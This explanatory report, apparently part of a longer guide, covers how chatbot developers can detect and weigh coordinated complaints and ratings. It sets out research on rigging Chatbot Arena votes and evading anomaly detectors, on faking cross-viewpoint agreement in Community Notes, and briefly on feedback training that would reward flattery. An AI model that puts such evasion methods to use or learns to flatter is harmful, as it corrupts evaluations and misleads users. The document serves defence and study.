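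The site shows the models' names only after the vote, to keep people from favoring a particular company. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that this is weak protection. A simple program that looked at word counts could recognize a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. In a simulation, it took 696 votes to move the second-placed model to first place and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model there. Casting those votes would take about 45,000 and 206,000 prompts, respectively, because the site pairs models at random and the chosen one seldom comes up.

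*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid most of the wait for the chosen model to appear. The scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can help the chosen one, for instance by lowering a close rival's score. In simulations using about 1.7 million real votes, attackers who cast 20,000 rigged votes across every pair raised their model by about ten places, compared with four for those who voted only when it appeared. In favorable cases, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

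Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that manipulating fewer than 2% of 100,000 real votes could raise many models by two or three places.

Min and colleagues also tested defenses, which matter more to a chatbot developer than the vote counts. Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row eliminated 80% of the gain from a crude attack. A statistical test for unusual voting caught a more sophisticated attack. But when the attackers made about 20% of their votes look normal, the test caught only 20% of the attackers, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past records reduced the gain from ten places to six or seven.

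All of these attacks were simulated, and the people running Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no real attempts. The number of votes an attack needs depends on how close the models' scores are, so the vote counts don't transfer to thumbs ratings or reports. The lesson about detection probably does transfer, because a group that knows what the developer looks for can mix in ordinary behavior to avoid being caught. A group attacking a platform chatbot also doesn't have to work out which model it is rating, because the chatbot's name is on every reply.

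### Signs of coordination

Developers can check for five main signs, all of which also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | How to check it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronized timing | Compare the number of reports per minute with the same hour on ordinary days | A news story, or a faulty update that affects everyone at once |
| Near-identical text | Measure how many unusual words the reports share | People are quoting the same reply |
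| Shared targets | Look for accounts that repeatedly report the same obscure replies | People interested in one subject read the same threads |
| A call to action on another site | Search for links to the reply from before the burst | Someone shared the reply only to discuss it |
| New or dormant accounts | Compare the accounts' age and past activity with those of usual reporters | People join, or come back, to complain about something that hurt them |

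The call to action is the most direct evidence, because a reaction is organized only if people acted on a shared call or plan. The call isn't always explicit. 4chan bans users who openly call for raids, and *You Know What to Do* (Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues, 2018) is named after the kind of hint that users post next to a link instead. The developer can't find a call made in a private group chat.

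The call also has to precede the reports. If the link appeared an hour after they began, it may have been a response to the outcry. Someone also has to have followed the call, which hardly anyone did in Operation Google. The developer can test this as Kumar and colleagues did, by comparing the reply with a similar one that nobody linked to. *TUBERAIDER* (2023) describes a way to estimate which forum a raid on a YouTube video came from, partly by checking whether comments peaked while a forum's thread was active.

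New accounts are the weakest sign of an organized reaction, because real victims open accounts to complain and experienced trolls may keep old ones for years. A stronger sign is that the same accounts have appeared together in earlier bursts, as the YouTube raiders did.

### Building a similarity network

To look for shared behavior among thousands of accounts, researchers build a similarity network, in which each point is an account and a line joins accounts that behave alike. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) sets out the usual steps. For reports on a chatbot, they would be:

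1. Choose the accounts, for example everyone who filed at least ten reports this month.
2. List the replies that each account reported.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Remove the weak links.
5. Find groups of accounts with many strong links among them.

A common measure for the third step is cosine similarity:

similarity(A, B) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the weight of reply i if account A reported it and 0 if it didn't, and bᵢ is the same for account B. If every reply has a weight of 1 and both accounts reported ten replies, the similarity is 0.8 with eight replies in common and 0.1 with one.

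Equal weights give too much importance to famous replies, which many people report independently. A standard remedy is to weight reply i by log(N/nᵢ), where N is the number of accounts and nᵢ is the number that reported it. Among 1,000 accounts, a reply that 800 reported gets a weight of 0.22, and one that only five reported gets 5.3. Since the formula multiplies the two accounts' weights, the obscure reply adds more than 500 times as much to the top of the fraction as the famous one when both accounts reported it.

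The method needs accounts with a history of reports. If 300 accounts have each filed one report, all on the same reply, every pair has a similarity of 1, whether the users belong to one forum or are strangers. That is why the first step requires a minimum number of reports from each account. When a single burst of reports comes from people who have never reported anything before, the developer has to rely on timing, wording and links from other sites.

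### Choosing the threshold

The fourth step requires deciding how similar two accounts must be to stay linked. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) criticizes the usual practice of picking a single threshold, because it divides behavior into coordinated and uncoordinated at an arbitrary point. The researchers instead raised the threshold gradually and observed which groups stayed linked. *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023) uses this approach to give each account a score from 0 to 1. The higher the threshold at which an account loses its last link, the higher its score.

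A score of this kind ranks accounts but doesn't show how much similarity chance alone would produce. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) estimates this by repeatedly shuffling the record of which account did what and comparing the real similarities with the shuffled ones. This gives each pair of accounts a p-value, the probability that chance alone would make them at least as similar as they are. The method can also combine evidence from several kinds of behavior, such as shared targets and similar wording.

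A developer who compares every pair of accounts has to allow for the number of comparisons. A thousand accounts make 499,500 pairs, so a threshold of p < 0.01 would link about 5,000 pairs by chance. To keep the chance of even one false link below 5%, the simplest correction requires a p-value below about one in ten million for each pair.

*Setting the clock* (2026) examines a similar choice about timing, which is how close together reports must be to count as coordinated. If two people each file a report at a random time on the same day, there is about an 8% chance that they file within an hour of each other and a 0.14% chance that they file within a minute. A one-hour window would therefore make many strangers look coordinated. A one-minute window would still match about 60 pairs among 300 strangers, and it would miss a group whose members acted over an evening.

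People can behave alike without having agreed to, and no threshold solves that problem. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) states the assumption behind most of these methods, that genuine users act independently and so behave in fairly different ways. But fans of the same team behave alike, and so do people who have just watched the same news program. A tiny p-value shows that two accounts are probably not independent, but it can't show that they followed a plan.

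In the most recent benchmark, *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) studied seven kinds of shared behavior in 26 labelled datasets of information operations, which are organized attempts to manipulate public debate. For nearly every kind of behavior, they could find a group of accounts that acted together far more than chance would predict. But the group's density did not indicate how well the method had found the actual operation. This is another reason for caution, because a developer who looks hard enough for a suspicious cluster among the people complaining will almost certainly find one.

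### Why many flagged bursts are spontaneous

Suppose that 10% of bursts of complaints are organized, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 bursts, it flags 90 of the 100 organized ones and 45 of the 900 spontaneous ones. A third of the flagged bursts are therefore spontaneous, even though the detector misclassifies only 5.5% of all bursts.

In general, the share of flagged bursts that are organized is

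sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of all bursts that are organized, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of spontaneous bursts that it wrongly flags. If only 1% of bursts are organized, the same detector is wrong about 85% of the bursts it flags.

Mariconti and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a program to predict from a YouTube video's title, description, transcript and thumbnail whether /pol/ users would raid it. Given one raided and one ordinary video, the program rated the raided one as riskier 94% of the time. But only 85 of the 14,975 test videos had been raided. The program caught 88% of them, about 75 videos, and wrongly flagged more than 2,000 others, so only 3% of its warnings were correct.

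The team also tested the program on videos already linked on /pol/, 16% of which had been raided. These videos resembled one another more, so the raided ones were harder to pick out, and the program caught only 69% of them. Yet 34% of its warnings were correct, about 11 times the earlier figure, because raids were much more common in this group. Recognizing a burst in progress should be easier than predicting one from a thumbnail, but the same approach makes sense. A developer can first pick out the bursts that follow a link on a forum known for raids, then look for other signs only in those.

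A second sign helps most when it is independent of the first. In the invented example, one flag makes the odds 2 to 1 that a burst is organized. A second flag, from a detector with the same error rates, would raise them to 36 to 1 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's. In practice, their mistakes are often related. When a television report about a chatbot's reply makes thousands of people complain about it in the same hour and in similar words, a timing detector and a wording detector can both wrongly flag the burst as organized.

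The most serious failures can produce the same pattern. When a faulty update makes a chatbot insult people for 16 hours, as happened with Grok in July 2025, users across the platform complain at the same time and quote the same replies. Some will have opened an account just to complain. A developer who automatically discards flagged bursts of complaints would therefore lose some of the most important ones.

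### Organized complaints can be true

A complaint may be true even when the detector correctly identifies a burst as organized, as with the patients' association and the painkiller dose. The campaign to save GPT-4o can serve as a real example because its participants organized openly and researchers have examined their claims.

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice and a larger wave of protest. Although ChatGPT is not a platform chatbot, and most of these users were complaining about losing a model rather than about a particular reply, OpenAI faced the same question of how much a loud, organized group should count.

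Far fewer people posted than the number of posts suggests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found that 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from nine days in August 2025 came from 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which covered eight months and 38 languages, found 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, or about ten each. Together, the people posting were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Of the posts in Wu's study that were clear enough to classify, 11% were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions.

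Those figures are weak evidence of whether the complaints were justified. About 40% of the posts that Wu could classify gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some of those reasons were claims that anyone could check. For example, users complained that ChatGPT switched them to a different model mid-conversation. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could do this when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen. Lai found that about 13% of posts described depending on GPT-4o for work and similar tasks, and some users said its sudden removal had disrupted their business. According to Wu, OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

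Another of the campaign's claims has held up less well. Many users called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the models directly instead of studying the protest, and concluded that empathy was not what had changed between generations. This is the right kind of evidence, though it may not settle the matter, since a model can score well on a test of empathy and still have a style that people find cold.

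The same organized group made at least one true claim and one doubtful one. Knowing that the campaign was organized would not have helped OpenAI tell which was which, so it had to check each claim separately.

People who have been harmed have particularly good reasons to organize. If 50 of the women whose photographs Grok altered in January 2026 had agreed in a group chat to report the images on the same evening, using a text one of them had drafted, a detector would have found synchronized timing, identical wording, a call to action and probably some new accounts. It would have correctly flagged the reaction as organized, but all 50 complaints would have been true.

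### What coordination changes about a count

Evidence of coordination should change how much weight a developer gives to the number of complaints. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to agree. They estimate how many independent answers the interviews are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of answers and ρ measures how closely they are correlated, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are all the same. If ρ is 0.1, 300 reports are worth about 10 independent ones, and if ρ is 0.01, they are worth about 75. A developer can seldom estimate ρ accurately for a burst of reports, but even a weak connection between the people reporting can make their reports much weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

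Coordination is a reason to discount the number of reports as a measure of, for example, how many users have seen a failure or object to it, but not a reason to discount separate pieces of evidence. If 50 women report 50 different images, the developer has 50 outputs to examine, however closely the women worked together, but only one if they all report the same image.

Coordination among users doesn't change whether an output broke the developer's policy, so graders should judge the output before they learn who reported it or how many people did.

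## Weighing reports and ratings

Social platforms had trouble with organized reporting long before chatbots had accounts there, so most of the evidence about false reports comes from moderating human users. In December 2021 Meta announced a policy against mass reporting and removed a network in Vietnam for breaking it. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, wrote that the network's members falsely reported activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government to get them removed from Facebook. They mainly used authentic and duplicate accounts, and filed hundreds or in some cases thousands of complaints against their targets. The Vietnamese government replied that the accounts Meta had removed belonged to "anti-state" elements, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*.

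Meta's policy applies to people who work together to get an account or post wrongly taken down. It doesn't cover a patients' association whose members all report a wrong painkiller dose, although they are mass reporting too. A developer who adopted the same policy would have to check whether the complaints were true before punishing anyone for filing them.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a law on online platforms, bases suspensions on each person's record instead. Under Article 23, which Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* reproduces, a platform must stop processing notices for a reasonable time from anyone who frequently files manifestly unfounded ones. It must warn the person first and assess each case separately. This deals with a persistent individual but not with a crowd, because if 300 people each file one false notice about a chatbot's reply, none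 has done so frequently. The rule also covers only notices about illegal content and complaints about moderation decisions, so developers have to make their own rules for thumbs ratings and most other feedback.

### How often platforms act on reports

Nobody outside the platforms knows how common mass reporting is. Meta reports more than 200 takedowns since 2017 in its overview *Security*, but the total combines mass reporting with brigading, espionage and covert influence operations. According to the European Commission, platforms in the EU must also publish how many users they suspend for misusing their services, but that number leaves out everyone they didn't catch.

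Platforms publish how many reports they receive and how often they act. According to Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026), users of its messaging app Snapchat filed 22.1 million in-app reports in the second half of 2025, and Snap took 6.9 million enforcement actions in response.

| Category | Reports | Enforcements | Enforcements per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 8,246,730 | 4,238,019 | 51 |
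| Drugs | 520,572 | 259,237 | 50 |
| Hate speech | 907,230 | 335,547 | 37 |
| Harassment and bullying | 4,538,512 | 622,465 | 14 |
| False information | 795,267 | 5,202 | 0.7 |
| Impersonation | 728,514 | 2,626 | 0.4 |
| All categories, including others | 22,125,467 | 6,858,386 | 31 |

Snap's own table lists 61.8% for sexual content in its column for the percentage of reports enforced, but that number is the category's share of all enforcements. The last column above is enforcements divided by reports.

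Even the corrected ratio doesn't show that 69% of reports were false. If ten people report one post and Snap removes it, ten reports may lead to only one enforcement. Some people also sincerely report things that are unpleasant but within the rules. The very low figure for false information could mean that users report whatever they disagree with, or that Snap's rule against false information is narrow.

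A platform may also ignore a report that is true. The campaign group WeMove Europe flagged 125 posts of Russian content on X that it considered illegal under EU rules, and X removed one of them, according to The Brussels Times' *Musk's platform X defies EU laws, permits 99% of illegal Russian content*. X left more than 50 of the other reports unacknowledged. The group may have misjudged some of the posts, but X's inaction is weak evidence that it misjudged 124.

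The ratio of enforcements to reports also varies between platforms. Jodel's *July 2025* (2026), which covers the app's users in Saudi Arabia, shows about 70 enforcements for every 100 reports of discrimination and violence. Snap's figure for hate speech is about half that. The two companies have different users, rules and ways of counting, so the gap is weak evidence of who reports more honestly.

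Some official counts are unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared two records that the Digital Services Act requires from platforms, a database of individual moderation decisions and a summary report. For actions prompted by an ordinary user's notice of illegal content, Snapchat had 1,755,538 in the database and 2,961 in its report. X had 388,095 in its report and none under that heading in the database. Facebook's two figures were closer, at 186,213 and 155,213. The researchers could not determine which record was right or why they differed.

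None of these figures separates coordinated reports from independent ones, or complaints about a chatbot from complaints about people, so a developer can't use Snapchat's or Facebook's false-report rate as its own. It has to have graders check a random sample of its own reports.

### Limiting what each account and group can add

The simplest protection is to count each account once per reply, however many reports it files. If 20 accounts each report the same reply 15 times, the developer counts 20 reports instead of 300. If there is good evidence that the 20 accounts act together as a cluster, the developer can count the whole cluster once. This amounts to setting ρ to 1 in the formula for the effective number of reports, so a cluster adds the same amount whether it has 20 members or 2,000.

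Under a per-account limit, each duplicate account counts as another person, and the people in the Vietnamese network had duplicate accounts. A per-cluster limit works only if the developer detects clusters correctly.

Separate replies that a cluster reports are still worth checking despite both limits. If it reports 1,000 of them, reading them all would take too much of the graders' time, but they can start with 20 chosen at random. If half of the 1,000 were failures, the chance of finding none among the 20 would be about one in a million, so the graders would almost certainly find one and know to review the rest. If only a tenth were failures, the graders would find none 12% of the time, and the developer might wrongly set the rest aside. Starting with 50 replies reduces that risk to about 0.5%.

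### Weighting people by their record

A developer can also give more weight to people who have been right before. In 2018 the Washington Post revealed that Facebook had begun doing something similar, scoring users' trustworthiness from zero to one. Morris (2018), in *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are*, described the score as one of several tools for judging risk. The Post's article, republished as South China Morning Post's *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*, said some users had begun falsely reporting items as untrue. Tessa Lyons, the product manager responsible, said people sometimes did so "simply because they disagree with the premise of a story", or because they were targeting a publisher. According to The Week's *Facebook is rating your trustworthiness*, the company checked reports of fake news to identify people who consistently made false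 ones.

To see how such weights work, suppose that a person who reads a reply judges it correctly with probability q, whether or not it is a failure. A report from that person multiplies the odds of a failure by q/(1 − q). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each report gets a weight, and the developer can add the weights up:

weight = ln(q / (1 − q))

Someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, while someone who is right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, has a weight of 0.2. The last column below starts from a 10% chance, before any reports, that the reply was a failure.

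| Who reports the reply | Total weight | Chance that it is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 independent people, each right 90% of the time | 6.6 | 99% |
| 30 independent people, each right 55% of the time | 6.0 | 98% |
| 30 people who copy one another, right 55% of the time | 0.2 | 12% |

Thirty poor judges provide nearly as much evidence as three good ones if each of the thirty read the reply and judged it independently. If one person decided and the other 29 followed, the developer has only that person's opinion. Wrongly treating the thirty as independent would make the developer 98% sure of a conclusion that has a 12% chance of being true.

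The weights are harder to estimate than they look from the formula, because q is the share of all replies a person judges correctly, not the share of their reports that are right. Suppose someone who is right 90% of the time reads 100 replies, including 10 failures. They will report 9 of the failures and 9 of the 90 acceptable replies. Graders will reject half of those reports, which a developer might mistake for a sign of guessing, although someone who was guessing would have 90% of their reports rejected.

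Most users also don't report most of what they see, so it is better to compare how often a person reports failures with how often they report acceptable replies. If someone reports 1% of the failures they see and 0.01% of the acceptable replies, the ratio is 100 and the weight is ln 100, or about 4.6, even though they leave nearly every failure unreported.

### Learning who is reliable

*Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm called Detective that learns these weights as it runs. For each user, it estimates how often they flag fake news and how often they leave genuine news alone. Each day, it uses the flags to choose a few items for an expert to review. The platform blocks an item only if the expert calls it fake, and the algorithm then uses the expert's answers to update its estimates for everyone who saw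 the item.

The researchers tested Detective in a simulation with 4,039 users, whose connections came from a real sample of Facebook friendships. In each of 100 rounds, 25 new items appeared and the expert could review five. Good users were right 90% of the time and "spammers" were wrong 90% of the time. Detective still worked well when most users were spammers, while a version that treated everyone as equally reliable got worse as the number of spammers grew.

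That result looks better than it is because people who are wrong 90% of the time are very informative. One can believe the opposite of what they report, which the formula does by giving them a weight of −2.2. Real trolls are unlikely to be so consistent, and the research on rigged votes for chatbots found that groups that mix in honest behavior are much harder to catch. Negative weights would also let people with terrible records protect a bad reply by reporting it, so a developer would be wise to set the minimum weight at zero.

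Detective also assumes that users flag items independently, so it would give the thirty people who copied one another a total weight of 6.0. A developer should therefore merge clusters before weighting people by their record.

New users are another difficulty. To avoid overconfidence, a common method adds one right and one wrong judgment to everyone's record before calculating q. Someone with three correct judgments out of three then has a q of 80% and a weight of 1.4, and someone with 30 out of 30 has a weight of 3.4. But a person with no record has a q of 50% and a weight of zero, so a system that relied only on records would ignore the many people who report a chatbot for the first time because it has just hurt them.

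Detective handles this by drawing a value for each user's accuracy at random from the range that the user's record allows, rather than using its best estimate. A newcomer's range is wide, so the algorithm sometimes treats the newcomer as an expert, sends the flagged item for review, and learns from the result. Tschiatschek and colleagues proved that this kind of exploration is necessary, because an algorithm that always uses its best estimate can keep following a user who is slightly better than chance and never discover that another user is always right.

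However, users' past accuracy may not predict their future accuracy well. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite a study of LinkedIn in which only a few users had a lasting skill at spotting fake accounts. A person may also be accurate about spam but unreliable about politics, so a developer should keep separate records for different kinds of complaint.

The records also include the mistakes of whoever judged the earlier reports. If X scored WeMove Europe by the share of its reports that X acted on, the group's accuracy would be below 1%, and X would have even less reason to read its next report. The developer should calculate accuracy from a random sample of reports that independent graders have checked, rather than from its own past decisions.

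Publishing the scores would make them easier to manipulate, but keeping them secret, as Facebook did, prevents users from challenging them. *Facebook gives you a trustworthiness score, but it’s top secret* (Ingram, 2018) reports that the company stressed that it had no single reputation score for each user and that the trust score was not an absolute measure of a person's credibility.

### Looking for agreement across a divide

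Bridging means scoring an item by the agreement of people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta uses the same core algorithm. It models each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how generous raters are in general.
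- iᵤ is the rater's tendency to be more or less generous than others.
- iₙ is the quality of the note, after allowing for everything else.
- fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, a positive or negative number that usually corresponds to a position between political left and right.
- fₙ is the note's viewpoint, on the same scale.

The algorithm finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, without any input about raters' politics, so people who rate the same notes in the same way end up with similar viewpoints. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product fᵤ · fₙ is positive and accounts for part of the high rating. X shows a note only if its quality, iₙ, is above 0.40 and its viewpoint is fairly close to neutral.

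A developer could use the same method by asking people to rate complaints about a chatbot, from 0 (unjustified) to 1 (justified). Suppose that 100 people rate two complaints. Ninety of them have a viewpoint of −1 and ten have a viewpoint of +1, none is unusually generous, and μ is 0.17, as in the real data. All ninety people on the larger side call complaint A justified, and all ten on the other side call it unjustified. The two sides give two equations:

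0.17 + iₙ − fₙ = 1

0.17 + iₙ + fₙ = 0

The solution is iₙ = 0.33 and fₙ = −0.5. Complaint A fails, although 90% of the raters supported it. On each side, 70% of the raters supported complaint B. Its viewpoint is 0 and its quality is 0.70 − 0.17 = 0.53, so it passes with less support than A had.

If another 900 people from the larger side arrive to support complaint A, its average rating rises from 0.90 to 0.99, but its quality remains 0.33. Bridging is therefore attractive to a developer who expects brigading. The real algorithm estimates all the values together and includes a penalty that keeps them small, so its results would differ somewhat from these.

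Bridging can't work with reports alone, because people who see nothing wrong with a reply don't file one. The developer has to ask people for their opinion, including people who would never have complained. Thumbs ratings can be positive or negative, but in private chats two users rarely rate the same answer, so their ratings can't be compared.

It is also slow and often inconclusive. Of 1.85 million notes written on X up to January 2025, 7.9% had the status "helpful", 4.0% "not helpful", and 88.1% needed more ratings.

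### Biased and hostile raters

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's published code on invented ratings. Nobody knows for certain which real notes deserve to appear, so Truong and colleagues gave each simulated note a true quality and a true viewpoint, which let them count the algorithm's mistakes.

When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. Real raters, however, see only a fraction of the notes. In simulations with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and a realistic pattern of who rated what, about 40% of helpful notes stayed unpublished, even though every rater was honest and conditions were fairly favorable. The figure exceeded 80% when some raters were much more generous than others. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of the notes the algorithm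 published were unhelpful.

The researchers then added hostile raters who marked down notes they recognized as helpful. When these raters made up about 12% of the total and did this every time, the algorithm published no helpful notes. If they targeted only one side's notes, they had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress every helpful note from that side, and the other side's notes were unaffected. The attack was easier when honest raters were polarized or rated mostly one side's notes. In the worst combination, 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

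X has a filter meant to catch such people, which removes raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the final decisions. The filter worked while hostile raters were rare, but once there were enough of them, they influenced the same decisions it used to check everyone's ratings. In the attacks on one side's notes, most of the raters it removed were honest.

Reaching 12% of the 1.15 million people in X's data would take about 138,000 hostile raters, which few campaigns could find. A chatbot developer with a panel of 500 volunteers is much more vulnerable, because 60 people would make up the same share. Truong and colleagues also modeled only that filter, without X's other protections, so their results describe the core algorithm better than X as a whole.

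They suggest modest remedies, such as encouraging people to rate notes from every side and removing raters who consistently undervalue published notes. A platform could also watch for a sudden fall in the number of notes published from one side, which dropped from about 20% to 1% in the simulated attack. But the algorithm often misjudged which side a note was on, so the platform would need an independent way to tell.

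### Fabricated agreement

Hostile raters can also try to promote a bad note. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied groups that fake diverse agreement with accounts that appear to hold opposing views but belong to the same people. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, so they know the system well but also have an interest in its reputation.

The researchers took real notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many extra ratings each would need to pass the threshold of 0.40. Of the notes with below-median quality and at least ten ratings, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten more. The figure was 7.0% with a narrower and better-tested range of viewpoints for the hostile accounts. Among notes in the bottom quarter for quality, at most 1.0% could pass with fewer than ten extra ratings, and none of the notes that raters had clearly rejected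 could. The researchers estimated that moving one vulnerable note would cost about $30.

The calculation covers only the core formula and leaves out several of X's safeguards. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and can discard their ratings. It recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters and holds back notes that depend on them. It also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, though this does little against accounts that already appear to be on both sides. A note that gets through attracts more readers and ratings, which may remove it. All this makes a lasting or repeated attack harder than the 10.7% suggests, but the paper doesn't estimate by how much.

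The most useful remedy in the paper is to ask a random sample of people for ratings. X has deployed a version of this. Contributors can still rate any note they like, but X now also calculates a score from the ratings it requested, and it doesn't show the note if the two scores differ too much. A group can't choose which of its accounts X will ask. If X asks 1% of eligible raters about each note, a group needs about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample. That hundredfold figure is calculated, not measured on the live system.

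A chatbot developer can easily copy this by drawing a new panel at random for each complaint. If 1% of a large pool of raters is hostile, a panel of 50 will have no more than one hostile member about 91% of the time. But if the group makes up 20% of the pool, each panel will have about ten hostile members, and random selection won't help. The developer then has the problem Truong and colleagues described, and the only real solution is a larger or better-vetted pool.

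### True complaints from small groups

Suppose a chatbot violates its developer's policy by mocking a religious minority's mourning customs with a word that outsiders don't recognize as an insult. Of 100 people who rate the complaint, all five who belong to the minority call it justified, and 19 of the other 95 agree. The average rating is 0.24, and if membership of the minority is unrelated to political viewpoint, the complaint's quality is only 0.24 − 0.17 = 0.07. To pass the threshold of 0.40, at least 53 of the other 95 would have to agree, and most of them don't know what the word means.

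The complaint may do no better if the minority is large and politically united. Selvam and colleagues explain that when a note's support comes from one narrow coalition, even a unanimous one, the formula attributes that support to viewpoint and the note's quality score stays low. The formula does not distinguish between a group that sees an injury others have missed and a group that is pursuing a grudge.

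Community Notes represents viewpoint with a single number, which Truong and colleagues note leaves out race, gender, age and class. Adding more numbers wouldn't necessarily help. Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm might then start to bridge differences in humor or writing style. And a formula that recognized the minority as a separate group would still require agreement from outside it.

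This is a serious objection to using bridging as a test of truth. Complaints from the women whose photographs Grok altered in January 2026 would have needed the agreement of a crowd that might have included people who had requested such images. The safety of a painkiller dose doesn't depend on whether the left and the right agree about it. Bridging is better suited to complaints where the policy depends on how different people see the reply, such as a complaint that an answer about an election is one-sided. For other complaints, the developer needs someone who knows the subject.

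The Digital Services Act similarly lets national regulators recognize expert organizations as "trusted flaggers", whose notices platforms must prioritize. One of them, the French group Point de Contact, sent 29,640 notifications in 2025, and platforms removed 28,800 pieces of content, or 97%, according to Better Internet for Kids. That rate can't be compared directly with Snap's 31 per 100, because the group specializes in illegal content and checks cases before it sends them. Still, it shows that a small organization can get platforms to act on its reports without needing a majority of users to support them.

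A developer could make similar arrangements with groups that represent patients, religious minorities or victims of image abuse. These groups have their own interests and can be wrong, so they should get faster reviews but not automatic decisions in their favor. The arrangement also doesn't help people whom no organization represents.

### Reports as a reason to review

Every way of weighing reports produces some errors. These are tolerable if a high score only means that somebody looks at the reply soon, but much worse if the score alone counts as a finding that the chatbot has failed.

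Even platforms' moderation decisions are often wrong. According to the European Commission, platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The error rate for all decisions is surely lower, because people mostly appeal when they expect to win. At Snap, where the median response time for reports was about one minute, users won back 6.8% of the locked accounts they appealed about. A chatbot doesn't appeal, so if a campaign gets a correct answer treated as a failure, the developer may never find out.

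Detective leaves the verdict to the expert. To choose what the expert reads, it ranks items by

priority = chance that the item is fake × number of people who would still see it

A chatbot developer can set a reply's priority by multiplying the chance that it is a failure by the number of people who have yet to see it, and should also multiply by how harmful that kind of failure is. Suppose that the three reliable people from the earlier example have reported a reply that 1,000 more people will see, and the thirty who copy one another have reported one that 100,000 more people will see. If the possible harm is the same, the priorities are about 990 and 12,000. A grader should read the second reply first, even though it is probably fine, because a failure there would reach many more people. The thirty people's reports get the reply read sooner but don't influence what the grader decides.

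Severe failures may need action before the review. If someone reports that a reply gives a home address and calls for an attack on the person who lives there, the developer can hide the reply at once and restore it if the report is false. A single report from a new account should be enough, since wrongly hiding a reply for an hour does little harm compared with what a real threat could do. Campaigners will sometimes abuse this to hide answers they dislike. The developer can limit the damage by reviewing hidden replies first and leaving the model unchanged until the review is complete.

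## Training on public feedback safely

A developer can learn from public reaction without training on it. If users report that a chatbot gave the wrong dose for a painkiller, staff can confirm the fault, write correct answers and train the model on those. Because staff write the answers, an organized group can't put its own into the model, though it can still waste the staff's time or draw their attention away from other faults.

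The best argument for training on users' ratings is that users often know more than hired labelers. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that people ask chatbots about subjects unfamiliar to labelers, and that the person who asked is usually well placed to judge the answer. Ratings are also cheap and plentiful. But nobody pays users to rate carefully, and the developer can't easily check whether they did.

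### Honest feedback is already biased

Meta uses ratings in a limited way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built separate models to predict users' reactions to a reply, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up and whether they would write again within ten minutes. In a small study, both predictions agreed closely with the team's main reward model, which was trained on comparisons made by trained annotators.

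Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictions were too biased to use as a target for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each and learns to score higher. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so training would have discouraged the model from asking questions. They also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or saying good night, so training would have rewarded flattery. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could do well by recognizing the activity without judging the reply. The predictions also depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

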